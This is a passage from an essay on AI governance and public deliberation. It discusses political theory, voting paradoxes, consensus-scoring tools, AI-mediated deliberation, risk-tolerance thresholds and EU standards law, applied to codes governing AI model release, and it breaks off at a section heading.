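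In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that a society can be both just and stable if people with very different outlooks accept its basic terms, each for their own moral reasons. He called this an overlapping consensus. He also thought that citizens who argue about those terms should offer reasons that others could reasonably accept, so "my faith forbids it" is not enough by itself.

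When people disagree about publishing model weights, pluralism means looking for a rule that both sides can endorse. One possible rule would let a provider publish the weights once independent testers have found that the model gives no substantial help in making weapons of mass destruction. A security official could accept this rule because it blocks the worst danger, and an open-source developer could accept it because most models would pass and no official could refuse permission on a whim.

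The two may agree less than they appear to, because they could read "substantial help" very differently. Rawls was also writing about constitutions and basic justice, and did not expect an overlapping consensus on every regulation. He distinguished such a consensus from a truce that lasts only as long as the balance of power. A company that signs the EU's Code mainly to get easier treatment from the regulator has accepted something closer to a truce.

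Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, distrusts the search for consensus. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that every consensus excludes someone and reflects who had power when it formed. She thinks democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them.

Mouffe's approach would draw attention to the people who lost, including those who think that publishing software is free speech and needs no test, and those who think that nobody should build such powerful models. A code in Mouffe's spirit would record that one side had won for now, describe the losing positions, and set a date when the losers could try again.

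A regulator can lift a ban next year, but can't take back weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Mouffe's approach of keeping the question open therefore seems to favour restrictions while the argument continues, which is what one side already wanted. Supporters of open release can answer that restrictions become hard to reverse too, because the companies that profit from them gain money and influence to defend them. So neither choice leaves the conflict fully open.

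Rawls seems more convincing about banning help with making biological weapons, since nearly every outlook supports the ban and nobody wants to renegotiate it every two years. Mouffe's approach better suits rules on releasing model weights, because the facts and people's views of them are still changing.

### Three majorities that contradict one another

An assembly cannot always settle a disagreement by majority vote, because with three or more options there may be no single majority view.

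Suppose an assembly made up of three equally large groups has to choose among three policies. Under open release, anyone may publish a model's weights. Under staged release, selected partners try the model before everyone gets it. Under licensing, a provider needs a regulator's permission.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source developers | Open release | Staged release | Licensing |
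| Safety researchers | Staged release | Licensing | Open release |
| Small businesses | Licensing | Open release | Staged release |

The small businesses like licences because they show which models are safe to build on. Staged release is their least favourite option because it gives the selected partners, usually bigger firms, a head start.

Each group's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Two-thirds of the members prefer open release to staged release, two-thirds prefer staged release to licensing, and two-thirds prefer licensing to open release. Whichever option the assembly picks, two-thirds of its members would prefer a particular alternative.

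If the chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the order decides the result:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open or staged release | Open release | Open release or licensing | Licensing |
| Staged release or licensing | Staged release | Staged or open release | Open release |
| Licensing or open release | Licensing | Licensing or staged release | Staged release |

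The option that the chair leaves out of the first vote always wins, so a chair who understands this can decide which rule is adopted while counting every vote correctly.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no clever method of counting can avoid every problem of this kind. His theorem covers any method that turns every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group. No such method can meet all of these conditions:

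- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how its members order those two.
- No member is a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's.

Democracy is still possible under this theorem, and some voting methods are still better than others, even though people sometimes read it as proof of the opposite. A method can violate a condition rarely and harmlessly. If every voter in a large electorate chose a ranking of three options at random, a circle of majorities would appear only about 9 percent of the time. Majority rule also works well when there are just two options. The theorem covers only rankings, so it doesn't rule out methods in which voters report how strongly they feel, although voters then have a reason to exaggerate.

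The theorem is not an argument for leaving the decision to officials or experts either. A committee of experts that has to combine its members' rankings faces the same problem. A single official would avoid it only by being the dictator that the last condition rules out. The theorem shows that whoever designs a procedure has to give up at least one of the conditions, and that this choice can change the result.

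Discussion can make a circle less likely. The Scottish economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority preferences can't form a circle if everyone's preferences fit a single scale, meaning that each person has a favourite point on it and likes options less the further they are from that point. Here the scale could run from open release through staged release to licensing. The developers' and safety researchers' preferences already fit this scale, but the small businesses' don't, because they rank staged release last.

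Suppose the businesses explain during the discussion that they object only to the head start, and the others agree that small firms should be among the selected partners. The businesses now rank licensing first, staged release second and open release third. Staged release then beats both alternatives by two to one, whatever the order of votes. The discussion has removed the circle, although the members still have three different favourites.

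Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. Christian List, Robert Luskin and colleagues reported in 2013 that participants' rankings in deliberative polls came closer to fitting one scale after discussion, mainly on issues that had received less public attention. But discussion can also bring up a second scale. Members debating safety may realise that they also disagree about how much power large companies should have, and this could create a circle. An organiser who insists on a single scale from "open" to "safe" would prevent the circle, but would also keep the question of power out of the debate.

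### How Polis scores agreement

Online exercises often avoid choosing among whole rules by scoring many short statements separately. This only moves the choice into the scoring formula. Polis, the tool behind Collective Constitutional AI, rewards statements that do well across groups of people who otherwise vote differently. For each group, it adds 1 to the number of agreeing votes and divides the result by the number of all votes plus 2. It then multiplies the results for all the groups:

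score = (agree₁ + 1) / (votes₁ + 2) × (agree₂ + 1) / (votes₂ + 2) × …

The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from counting too much. A group that hasn't voted gets one-half, and a group with a single agreeing vote gets two-thirds instead of 100 percent. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the multiplication is meant to prevent a "tyranny of the majority", since one small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low.

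Suppose 1,000 people vote, and Polis sorts them into groups of 800 and 200. Statement A, that companies should be free to publish weights, wins 90 percent of the large group and 10 percent of the small one. Statement B, that companies should publish their safety tests along with any weights, wins 65 percent of the large group and 60 percent of the small one. Statement A gets more votes overall, 740 to 640, but its score is 721/802 × 21/202, or about 0.09, while statement B scores 521/802 × 121/202, or about 0.39.

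Remesh, a similar platform, uses a different formula, the level of agreement in the least supportive group. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) proposes a single formula with two settings that control how much extra weight the least supportive group gets and how much a group's size counts. Different settings give different results for the same votes.

| Scoring rule | Statement A | Statement B | Winner |
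|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all participants who agree | 74% | 64% | A |
| Average in which each group counts by the square root of its size | 63% | 63% | Tie |
| Polis score | 0.09 | 0.39 | B |
| Agreement in the least supportive group | 10% | 60% | B |

None of the rules in this table is neutral. The first treats people equally, so a large group can outvote a small one every time. The last gives a group of 200 people as much power to block a statement as a group of 800. An organiser has to decide how much protection a minority deserves, and calling the result "the consensus" hides that decision.

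*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows a stranger property of the Polis score, using groups of 70 and 30 people. If 60 percent of each group agree with a statement, it scores 0.36 (leaving out the added 1 and 2). If only 30 of the 70 agree with a statement but all 30 of the smaller group do, it scores 0.43. Both statements have 60 supporters, but the second scores higher even though most of the larger group did not support it. Remesh's rule would rank the first statement higher.

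The score also depends on how the software draws the groups. If 40 artists belong to the group of 800 and all reject a statement, they can lower that group's agreement by at most 5 percentage points, however much the statement would harm them. More groups mean lower scores. A statement with 60 percent support in every group scores 0.36 with two groups and 0.08 with five, so scores from different exercises are not comparable. A "pass" lowers the score as much as a "disagree", although the person may not have understood the statement.

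Blair and colleagues would drop the fixed groups. To score a statement, they take every other statement in turn, split participants into those who approved it and those who didn't, and check how well the statement being scored did on both sides. They then average the results. On real voting data, their rankings held up better than Polis's when many votes were missing. This method would give the 40 artists a better chance of being noticed, provided someone had submitted a statement that set them apart.

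None of these formulas measures whether a statement is useful. Almost everyone can support "AI should be safe", so it would rank above any proposal that specified how safe. Mouffe would probably add that ranking statements by agreement puts the real conflict at the bottom of the list. Anthropic's 2023 exercise lost its opposing statements on liberty and the common good this way, although a company may well have to choose between those values.

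### AI as a mediator

An AI system can also write the statements itself. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested such a system with 5,734 people in the UK. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement through free and reasoned discussion. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind.

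The participants worked in small groups, usually of five, and never spoke to each other. Each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined these predictions in a simulated election, and the members ranked the leading statements themselves. The members then wrote criticisms of the winner, the system used these to draft new versions, and the members voted again.

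An election among statements can use the Schulze method, which can find a winner even when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Under Arrow's theorem, the method must break at least one fairness condition, and it breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives. This means that adding or removing a losing statement can change which of the others wins.

In 75 groups, one randomly chosen participant also acted as a human mediator. Members preferred the machine's statements to the human's 56 percent of the time, a modest lead over people who had some training and a promised bonus but were not professional mediators. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

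Members' views also moved closer together. The gap between the share who agreed with a proposal and the share who disagreed grew by about eight percentage points on average, equivalent to four people in 100 changing sides. In one set of groups, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge, so the statements seem to have caused the convergence.

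The system's statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29 percent of members on average, and the first statements gave their views the same weight. After the criticisms, that weight rose to about 36 percent. Even so, members' own opinions shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

In a further test, 200 people chosen to mirror the UK population met online for three one-hour sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, while views on Brexit did not change. The participants heard no experts, so the process was much more limited than a full citizens' assembly.

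Someone who shares Mouffe's outlook will ask whether agreement was the right goal. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can describe a disagreement, and that members may endorse it because it is fair to both sides. That is a good use for such a system, but its designers trained it to win approval, and people may approve of a pleasant sentence that avoids the issue. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, objects that AI should support the human relationships in democratic discussion, and that participants can't form these relationships if they never meet.

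*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay on the same system, warns that with large groups the system might write bland statements or include opinions nobody had expressed. It may also misread people who don't write in standard English. The essay suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in stages. This makes each step easier to check, but the views of a scattered minority could be lost. If 100 people share a view and one of them sits at each table, every table might drop it, and nobody at the next stage would know that a tenth of the participants held it.

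Similar problems arise when officials use AI to summarise a consultation. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, gives the hypothetical case of 10,000 comments on a transport plan, of which 200 concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary may group those 200 under "community impact" or omit them. Weinberg wants independent tests of whether a tool preserves dissenting and rare views as well as human summarisers do, and would bar tools that fail. Participants should also be able to see how the tool classified their comments and report mistakes.

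Using a provider's own system would need even more care. Google lobbied over the text of the EU's Code and then signed it. If the AI Office used a Google model to summarise comments on the next version, people would have reason to worry about the summary even if it were perfect, as they did about the consultants in the first round.

AI can also distort the comments themselves. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) mentions AI-generated contributions meant to change the result of a consultation, but gives no figures on how common they are. One person with a chatbot could write nearly 430 submissions in a day, each in a different style, which is as many as the consultation on the Code drew.

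A ban on AI-written comments would be hard to enforce and would hurt people who use a chatbot to write in a foreign language. It makes more sense to check that each contributor is a real person or organisation, and to judge the arguments without counting them, because an official learns no more from reading a good point 400 times than from reading it once. Where numbers do matter, a random sample is safer than a count of comments.

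### What to require of a code

A code can't satisfy everyone, but outsiders can check whether its drafters took disagreement seriously. The theories and experiments above suggest five requirements.

| Requirement | How an outsider could test it | Example for a rule on releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| A range of views at the start | Ask people who hold each view whether the opening document states it fairly | The document describes open release, staged release, licensing and a complete ban before anyone drafts a rule |
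| Recorded dissent | Ask the dissenters whether the published record is accurate | A group that opposes all testing explains why in a note beside the rule |
| Reasons for rejected proposals | Pick 50 proposals at random and count how many received a specific answer | The drafters explain why they rejected licensing |
| A common minimum with room for variation | Check that the text separates what every provider must do from what each may decide | Every provider must test for help with weapons, but may choose its own method or set a stricter limit |
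| Dates for revision | Check that the text names a date, says who can ask for an earlier review, and says what happens if none takes place | The rule expires after two years unless the drafters renew it |

Wu and Bodhwani's two measures of Overton pluralism would work well for the opening document. Coverage is the share of people's actual views that the document includes, and validity is the share of views in the document that people actually hold. Adding invented positions may make the document look open-minded, but it lowers validity. The drafters should also decide how to count or score support before they see any votes, since they could otherwise pick the formula that favours their own side.

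Publishing dissents from a rule could let a company quote them in court or use them as an excuse for ignoring the rule. But many courts publish judges' dissents and their judgments are just as binding, and later courts sometimes adopt the dissenting view. A published dissent on the EU's decision to take discrimination off the mandatory list would give the next drafters a starting point.

Giving reasons in a separate reply to every comment would be a lot of work. The drafters could instead group identical proposals and answer each group once, as long as contributors could see which group their proposal was in. An answer such as "we considered this carefully" should not count as a reason, because it would fit any proposal.

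The common minimum is the hardest part to set. If it is too low, a company can call almost anything a legitimate variation, and if it is too high, everyone is bound by one group's values. Variation makes most sense when it affects only people who have accepted it, as with the tone of a chatbot that adults choose to use. It makes much less sense for dangerous model weights, because a single provider with a looser limit puts everyone at risk.

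For the same reason, a rule on releasing model weights should also require a review before the first release of any model clearly more capable than those already available. Nobody can undo such a release, so a review date two years away is not enough. The review has to happen while the people who object can still affect the outcome.

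## Which parts of a technical code the public can decide

To object to a model before its release, people need to understand something about its safety tests, and many scientists doubt that the public can. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) presents their case by citing the French physicist Étienne Klein, who argues that scientific truth comes from testing, not agreement, so giving everyone an equal voice in it makes no sense. He is right to that extent, because a vote can't change how often a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent.

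Ter-Minassian cites the COVID-19 lockdowns as an example of experts rightly overriding public opinion. Epidemiologists could estimate how many deaths closing schools would prevent, but they had no special knowledge of how much schooling children should lose to prevent those deaths. Governments had to answer both questions with one decision, which made it easy to think the science had settled both.

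### Three questions in one clause

Evidence can show whether an answer to a question of fact is right. Questions of method are about how best to find that answer, and questions of value are about what people should want and what they should give up for it. Safety rules often combine all three kinds of question in a single phrase.

The Code's Measure 4.1 requires an "appropriate" safety margin. Suppose a company considers a score of 50 on a test of weapons knowledge too dangerous. Outsiders later got its earlier models to score higher than the company had, by 5 points on average and 15 in the worst case. The company could therefore set its limit at 45 to allow for the average gap, or at 35 to allow for the worst.

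The earlier scores are facts, and evaluators are the right people to say whether old models are a good guide to a new one, because that is a question of method. But the choice between 45 and 35 also depends on how long people should wait for a useful model in return for more protection, and evaluators know no more about that than anyone else.

### Five measures from the safety chapter

The same mixture runs through the European Commission's safety chapter.

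| What the Code has to settle | Who knows most about it | Value choice that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks count as systemic | Engineers, lawyers and people who have suffered the harm | Which harms a company must look for before release |
| Where the risk tiers lie | Evaluators and specialists such as biologists | Whether to risk more false alarms or more missed dangers |
| When a risk is acceptable | Risk analysts, for the size of the risk | How much danger people should bear, and for whose benefit |
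| When outsiders must test a model | Evaluators and auditors | Whether to wait if no qualified tester is available |
| What the company publishes | Security specialists and the company | What people are owed besides protection |

Companies must consider four systemic risks. Measure 2.1 also requires them to look for others, and an appendix gives examples, including "non-human welfare". An economist could estimate whether a model will lead to more factory farming, but no test can show whether an AI code should cover the suffering of hens. The appendix also lists features that help to mark a risk as systemic, such as speed and irreversibility, which fit a pandemic better than a slow loss of privacy. That ranking of harms is defensible, but other people could reasonably rank them differently.

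Setting the tiers is mostly work for specialists, but a technical choice can affect whose harms get noticed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's capabilities, on which the Code bases its tiers, are only a proxy for risk. Capabilities don't reflect, for instance, how many people want to carry out an attack, and they work poorly as a proxy for harm to fundamental rights, which a performance test may not reveal.

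Companies are also vague about their risk thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' published frameworks against criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight companies scored 10 percent or less for numerical risk thresholds. Many thresholds used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much help to a weapon-maker counts as meaningful. A group of residents could reject that phrase as too vague, even if they couldn't design a better biology test.

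Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires independent outsiders to test a model unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find anyone qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example of a search. If nobody suitable responds, the company must take the extra uncertainty into account, but it may still go ahead. Specialists should define "qualified", but the public can decide whether companies should be allowed to go ahead without a tester. Few people would board a new type of aircraft that had skipped its inspection because no inspector was free, but waiting for a tester would also delay whatever good the model would do.

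Under Measure 10.2, a company publishes summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company may remove sensitive commercial information, while the AI Office gets the full versions. Security specialists can best judge which details would help an attacker. But safety is the measure's only reason for publication. Someone who has to live with a risk might think the company owes them an explanation even if it makes nobody safer, and technical findings could not disprove that view.

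### One in a million, across 450 million people

Companies already disagree about how much harm is too much. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied, xAI set its misuse threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's bar for severe harm was much higher: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither stated what probability of such harm it would accept. Stelling and colleagues found that no company documented how it had set its risk tolerance, and nearly all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input.

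The Code has much more detail on who inside a company is responsible for a risk than on whom the company should consult outside it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a detailed checklist for internal responsibility, but companies get no comparable help in deciding whom to consult.

Britain has debated such limits in public since the 1980s. After an inquiry into the planned Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, so that Parliament and the public could respond. In response, HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992. It calls a risk tolerable if people will live with it for a benefit but expect someone to keep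 reducing it, and acceptable if they will take it more or less as it is.

| Yearly risk of death for one person | How HSE used the figure | Expected deaths a year if all 450 million EU residents bore it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | The most any member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant | 45,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear power stations | 4,500 |
| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable, given a benefit and proper precautions | 450 |

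HSE settled on one in a million because a risk that small doesn't change how people ordinarily behave. It is roughly the yearly risk of being electrocuted at home, and about a hundredth of the risk of dying in traffic. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) warns that a risk can be low for each person while the total across the population is unacceptable, so HSE's figure does not mean that any activity may kill 450 Europeans a year. This warning matters more for a widely used AI model, which could endanger everyone, than for a chemical plant, which mainly endangers its neighbours.

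Experts can compare the 450 deaths with other risks and with possible benefits. About 20,000 people die on EU roads each year, and a model that speeds up medical research might save far more than 450 lives. But the people who die may not be the ones who benefit. If all 450 deaths fell among 450,000 workers in one industry, each worker would face a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, while the EU average would still be 1 in a million.

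The British public did not always judge a risk by its average either. In the mid to late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year, which is below the level of risk that HSE considers broadly acceptable. People were still concerned, because some landlords put their tenants at risk to avoid paying for simple safety checks.

Putting a money value on preventing deaths still involves a value choice. In 2001, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so preventing 450 a year would be worth about £450 million a year. It thought the value should be higher for dangers people are especially averse to. Spackman's *Valuation of health and safety benefits* describes research HSE commissioned because people fear some causes of death considerably more than others. Researchers can measure that fear, but their measurements don't show whether a rule should give it extra weight.

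### Why the figure fits catastrophes badly

A yearly risk of one in a million per person can describe very different dangers:

| Danger | Chance in any year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered accidents | Certain | 450 | 450 |
| A large attack | 1 in 1,000 | 450,000 | 450 |
| An engineered pandemic | 1 in 100,000 | 45 million | 450 |

Over a century, the accidents would kill 45,000 people, while the pandemic would have a 0.1 percent chance of happening. If it did happen, it would kill a tenth of the population and probably wreck hospitals, governments and the food supply. People can learn from scattered accidents and tighten the rules, but after a pandemic of that size it would be too late. Someone who cares only about expected deaths would treat the three dangers as equally bad, but many people would disagree without having miscalculated.

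HSE therefore has a separate limit for disasters. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single industrial site as intolerable if the chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 50,000 Europeans would cause 50 expected deaths a year. That is a risk of 1 in 9 million for each resident, well within the broadly acceptable range. But the attack would be five times as likely as HSE would tolerate for an accident that killed 50.

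HSE based the disaster limit on a political judgment rather than on physics. After discussion in Parliament, ministers had judged the remaining risk from the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, to be just tolerable. HSE cautions that the limit applies directly only to major industrial sites. Applying it to AI would be a new decision, and someone would have to choose whether it covers each model, each company or the whole industry. If ten companies each ran a separate risk at the limit of 1 in 5,000 a year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1 in 500 a year, or 2 percent over a decade.

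The choice of baseline affects how much risk a code allows. Ziosi and colleagues report that many developers measure only how much risk a model adds to what already exists, including competitors' models. If each new model is allowed to be 10 percent riskier than the last, the risk can more than double after eight releases, even though every model met the limit.

A numerical limit is also useless without an estimate to compare it with. Nuclear engineers know well how often pumps and valves fail, but HSE still called its figures broad estimates. The Code lets companies describe a risk in words such as "moderate", and nobody can say whether a moderate risk is above or below 1 in 5,000. For now, the public could more usefully say which kinds of disaster need the strictest precautions, and how sure a company should be that a model is safe before releasing it.

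### How non-experts have done on technical subjects

People from outside engineering have changed these limits before. Michael Barnes, the barrister who ran the inquiry into a new nuclear station at Hinkley Point, proposed a limit for people exposed to such a plant that was ten times stricter than HSE's. HSE adopted it as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because they could meet it, but kept the looser limit for industry in general. It also wrote that final judgements about tolerable risk are "not matters for experts alone". But Barnes had far longer to hear witnesses than the few days most citizens' panels get.

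Some of the best evidence on ordinary residents comes from energy policy. Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas electricity companies held weekend-long deliberative polls of their customers on how to meet future demand. James Fishkin, who devised the method, reports that the average share of customers willing to pay more for renewable power rose from 52 to 84 percent. After learning what the power would cost, customers still had to decide for themselves how much cleaner air was worth to them.

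In 2017, South Korea asked 471 citizens whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. They studied the subject for about a month and then met for three days. Support for finishing the reactors rose from 37 to 60 percent, largely because undecided people made up their minds. Scores on a knowledge test also rose. A smaller majority, 53 percent, wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in the long run. The participants had evidently separated the decision about the two reactors from the question of how much the country should rely on nuclear power, which many politicians on both sides had failed to do.

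Genome editing raises harder moral questions. In 2022, a British citizens' jury of 21 people with personal experience of genetic conditions spent four days discussing whether the law should ever allow doctors to edit the genes of embryos. Most wanted the government to consider changing the law. The jurors knew things about living with these conditions that a geneticist may not. But a jury without that experience might have decided differently, so the organisers' choice of whom to invite may have affected the result.

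Organisers can also influence people's answers through the information they provide. The British government held meetings with about 1,000 members of the public as part of its 2007 consultation on nuclear power. Greenpeace complained about the information given to participants, and the market research profession's standards body ruled that some of it was misleading or unbalanced enough to risk leading them towards a particular answer.

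Discussion can also make people more extreme. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together small groups of residents from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs to discuss subjects including a treaty on global warming. Members of each group mostly agreed from the start. After talking, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. The groups had no opposing experts to question, so the study is a good argument for mixed groups and balanced evidence, but a weaker one against citizens' assemblies that have both.

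Even a well-run assembly depends heavily on its experts. The members of France's climate convention began with little specialist knowledge and produced 149 proposals in seven sessions. But Ter-Minassian reports that some members felt the experts were steering them, particularly when the experts' advice conflicted with what the members wanted. Activists also lobbied members near the venue.

On the whole, these cases suggest that ordinary people can learn enough to make a difficult trade-off. It is much less clear that they can tell when an expert is wrong. A panel's best protection against such errors is to hear from experts who disagree and will point out each other's mistakes.

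### Where an assembly's work should stop

In August 2026, the essay *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* proposed a different role for assemblies in each of four tasks. Assemblies should set values in advance, including how much risk to bear. They should not diagnose technical incidents, because that requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes access to dangerous information. In an emergency, officials should choose the response within limits that an assembly helped set beforehand. Afterwards, an assembly should review whether the officials acted legitimately.

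This division is sensible, and it answers much of the complaint that deliberation is too slow. But it assumes that diagnosis and values can be neatly separated. Suppose a provider discovers a new trick that may make its model give working instructions for a dangerous virus. Biologists think the instructions have a 5 percent chance of working. Hospitals in several countries use the same model to decide which emergency patients to see first. The AI Office has to decide that evening whether to have the model taken offline.

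Estimating the 5 percent is diagnosis, but deciding whether 5 percent is enough to act on is not. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. If *F* is the harm of a false alarm and *M* the harm of missing a real danger, it makes sense to take the model offline when the probability of danger is greater than

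*F* / (*F* + *M*)

How probable the danger must be before the model is taken offline depends on how much worse it would be to miss the danger than to raise a false alarm. The threshold is 1 percent if missing it would be 99 times as bad, and 10 percent if it would be nine times as bad. If the estimated probability falls between those figures, the model should go offline under the first threshold but stay online under the second. A biologist who reports "no credible threat" has therefore already chosen a threshold for everyone else.

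An assembly could deal with part of this problem in advance by saying roughly how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. It could also require experts to report a probability instead of a verdict. But an assembly that met in the spring would probably not have thought about hospitals. It could allow an exception for essential services, although every exception gives officials more discretion.

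The later review has a similar difficulty. To judge whether the officials acted reasonably, assembly members would need to know whether 5 percent was a fair estimate, so they would have to re-examine the diagnosis. The details might also be too dangerous to share with them. Independent investigators with access to the secret evidence could report on how well the biologists had worked, and the assembly could then judge what the officials did with the estimate. The essay's line between technical and public questions works well for deciding who should examine the instructions, but how much certainty to demand is partly a technical question and partly a public one.

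### Three ways to share the work

Citizens could set the aims and leave the drafting to experts. This gives citizens early influence, but the experts may find that a seemingly clear aim is too vague to write into a rule. Suppose an assembly asks that AI be "as safe as flying". Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. A chatbot has no flight hours, so the drafters might count conversations instead. If they allowed one catastrophe per billion conversations, and people held a billion a day, the rule would permit one catastrophe a day. The drafters would need to ask the assembly what it meant.

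Experts could instead offer several worked-out options and let citizens choose. For weapons risks, one option might let a company release a model after its own tests. Another might require outside tests, which would take two months longer, and a third might restrict the most capable models to vetted users. This is the best method for setting a limit on risk because citizens would see the consequences of each option before choosing. Its weakness is that experts decide which options to include, and they can make their favourite look moderate by placing it between two bad ones. Having experts with opposing views write the options together would help, as would letting citizens ask for an option that is missing.

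Reviewing a finished draft takes citizens the least time, and they would be good at spotting unclear phrases like "meaningful uplift". However, the big choices are hard to reopen by then, as civil society groups found when their workshop came after the third draft of the EU's Code. A review works better as a final check on one of the other methods than as the public's only chance to take part.

Specialists tend to reserve decisions about trade-offs for themselves. Ziosi and colleagues include affected members of the public among those who should work out when a risk is acceptable. But for trade-offs between competing goals, such as those involved in deciding whether to release a model, they name only companies and experts. Involving the public in both kinds of decision would make more sense.

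In Britain's system for workplace chemicals, as HSE described it in 2001, a scientific working group first asked whether workers could breathe a substance every day with minimal risk. If they could, it proposed a limit on that basis. Substances that cause cancer often had no identifiable safe level. In those cases, a second committee weighed the danger to health against the cost of reducing it. Both groups included employers' and employees' representatives as well as scientists. The public could comment on the proposed limit, which came with a summary of the toxic effects and, where no safe level could be identified, an analysis of costs and benefits.

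The AI Office could adapt this procedure when it reviews the Code. Its Scientific Panel would first say whether there is a level of capability at which the danger is negligible. If the Panel couldn't identify one, it would set out several possible limits, with the likely harm and delay under each, and a citizens' panel would recommend one of them.

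## Whether codes and standards written outside parliament can carry public authority

If a citizens' panel recommended a limit on risk, someone would still have to write it into a code or a standard, and no parliament votes on either. This has already led to a legal dispute over harmonised standards. Private organisations write them, but the EU's highest court has ruled that they are part of EU law. Campaigners conclude that the public should be able to follow the drafting, while the European Commission answers that a draft is not yet law.

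### From request to citation

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly set "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. Regulation 1025/2012 sets out the procedure.

| Stage | What happens | Where outsiders can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission asks the standards organisations for standards on particular legal duties | The Commission consults four EU-funded groups that speak for consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses |
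| Drafting | JTC 21's experts agree on a text, while Commission officials observe and advise | Experts whom a national standards body appoints can take part, as can the four groups |
| Public enquiry | National bodies collect comments on the draft | Anyone with an interest can comment |
| Vote | The national bodies vote on the final text | Only the national bodies vote |
| Review | The Commission checks the text against the law and its own request | Outsiders have no formal role |
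| Citation | The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal | Anyone can ask to read the standard |
| Objection | Parliament or a member state objects, and the Commission keeps, restricts or withdraws the reference | Citizens can lobby politicians to object |

The Commission sent its first request for AI standards on 22 May 2023, before the AI Act had passed, and a revised one in 2025. The revised request covers the duties for high-risk systems, such as those on data, human oversight and quality management.

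Drafting is the most influential stage of standard-setting and the hardest for an outsider to join. A national body has to appoint each expert who takes part, and some of these bodies charge a fee. CEN and CENELEC rules restrict working documents to participating organisations. Experts who pass on information omitted from a meeting's official minutes may not identify one another without consent.

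The public enquiry is much more open, but it comes late. The procedure takes six years on average, including three for drafting, according to the Council of the EU. People who comment at the enquiry see the proposed text but not the options the experts rejected. Parliament can intervene directly only after the standard has been cited, and even then the Commission decides how to respond to its objection.

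### Crushed stone and chemistry sets

The first of the two main judgments, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), began with a youth centre in Dublin that cracked because the crushed stone under its floors contained pyrite, a mineral that can make stone swell. The builder paid for repairs and sued the supplier. A harmonised standard covered this kind of stone, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the EU court could interpret the standard, since a private organisation had written it.

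In an Irish contract dispute over stone, the Court of Justice treated a privately written standard as a measure that implements EU law. The standard has legal effects because whoever follows it gains a legal presumption once the Commission has published its reference. The Commission also requests the standard and monitors the work, and legislation strictly limits what the standard may contain. The Court left the Irish courts to decide whether the stone was good enough under the contract, so a standard with public authority in one area of law need not settle every dispute about the product.

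*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) was about who may read a standard. Two nonprofits had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused to protect the commercial interests of standards bodies, which sell their texts. The Court ruled that the public interest in disclosure outweighed those interests, because people must be able to find out what EU law requires. A parent may need the standard to check whether a chemistry set is lawful, for example. According to the Council of the EU, people can now read eligible standards through websites run by the national bodies and the Commission.

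### Whether openness extends to drafts

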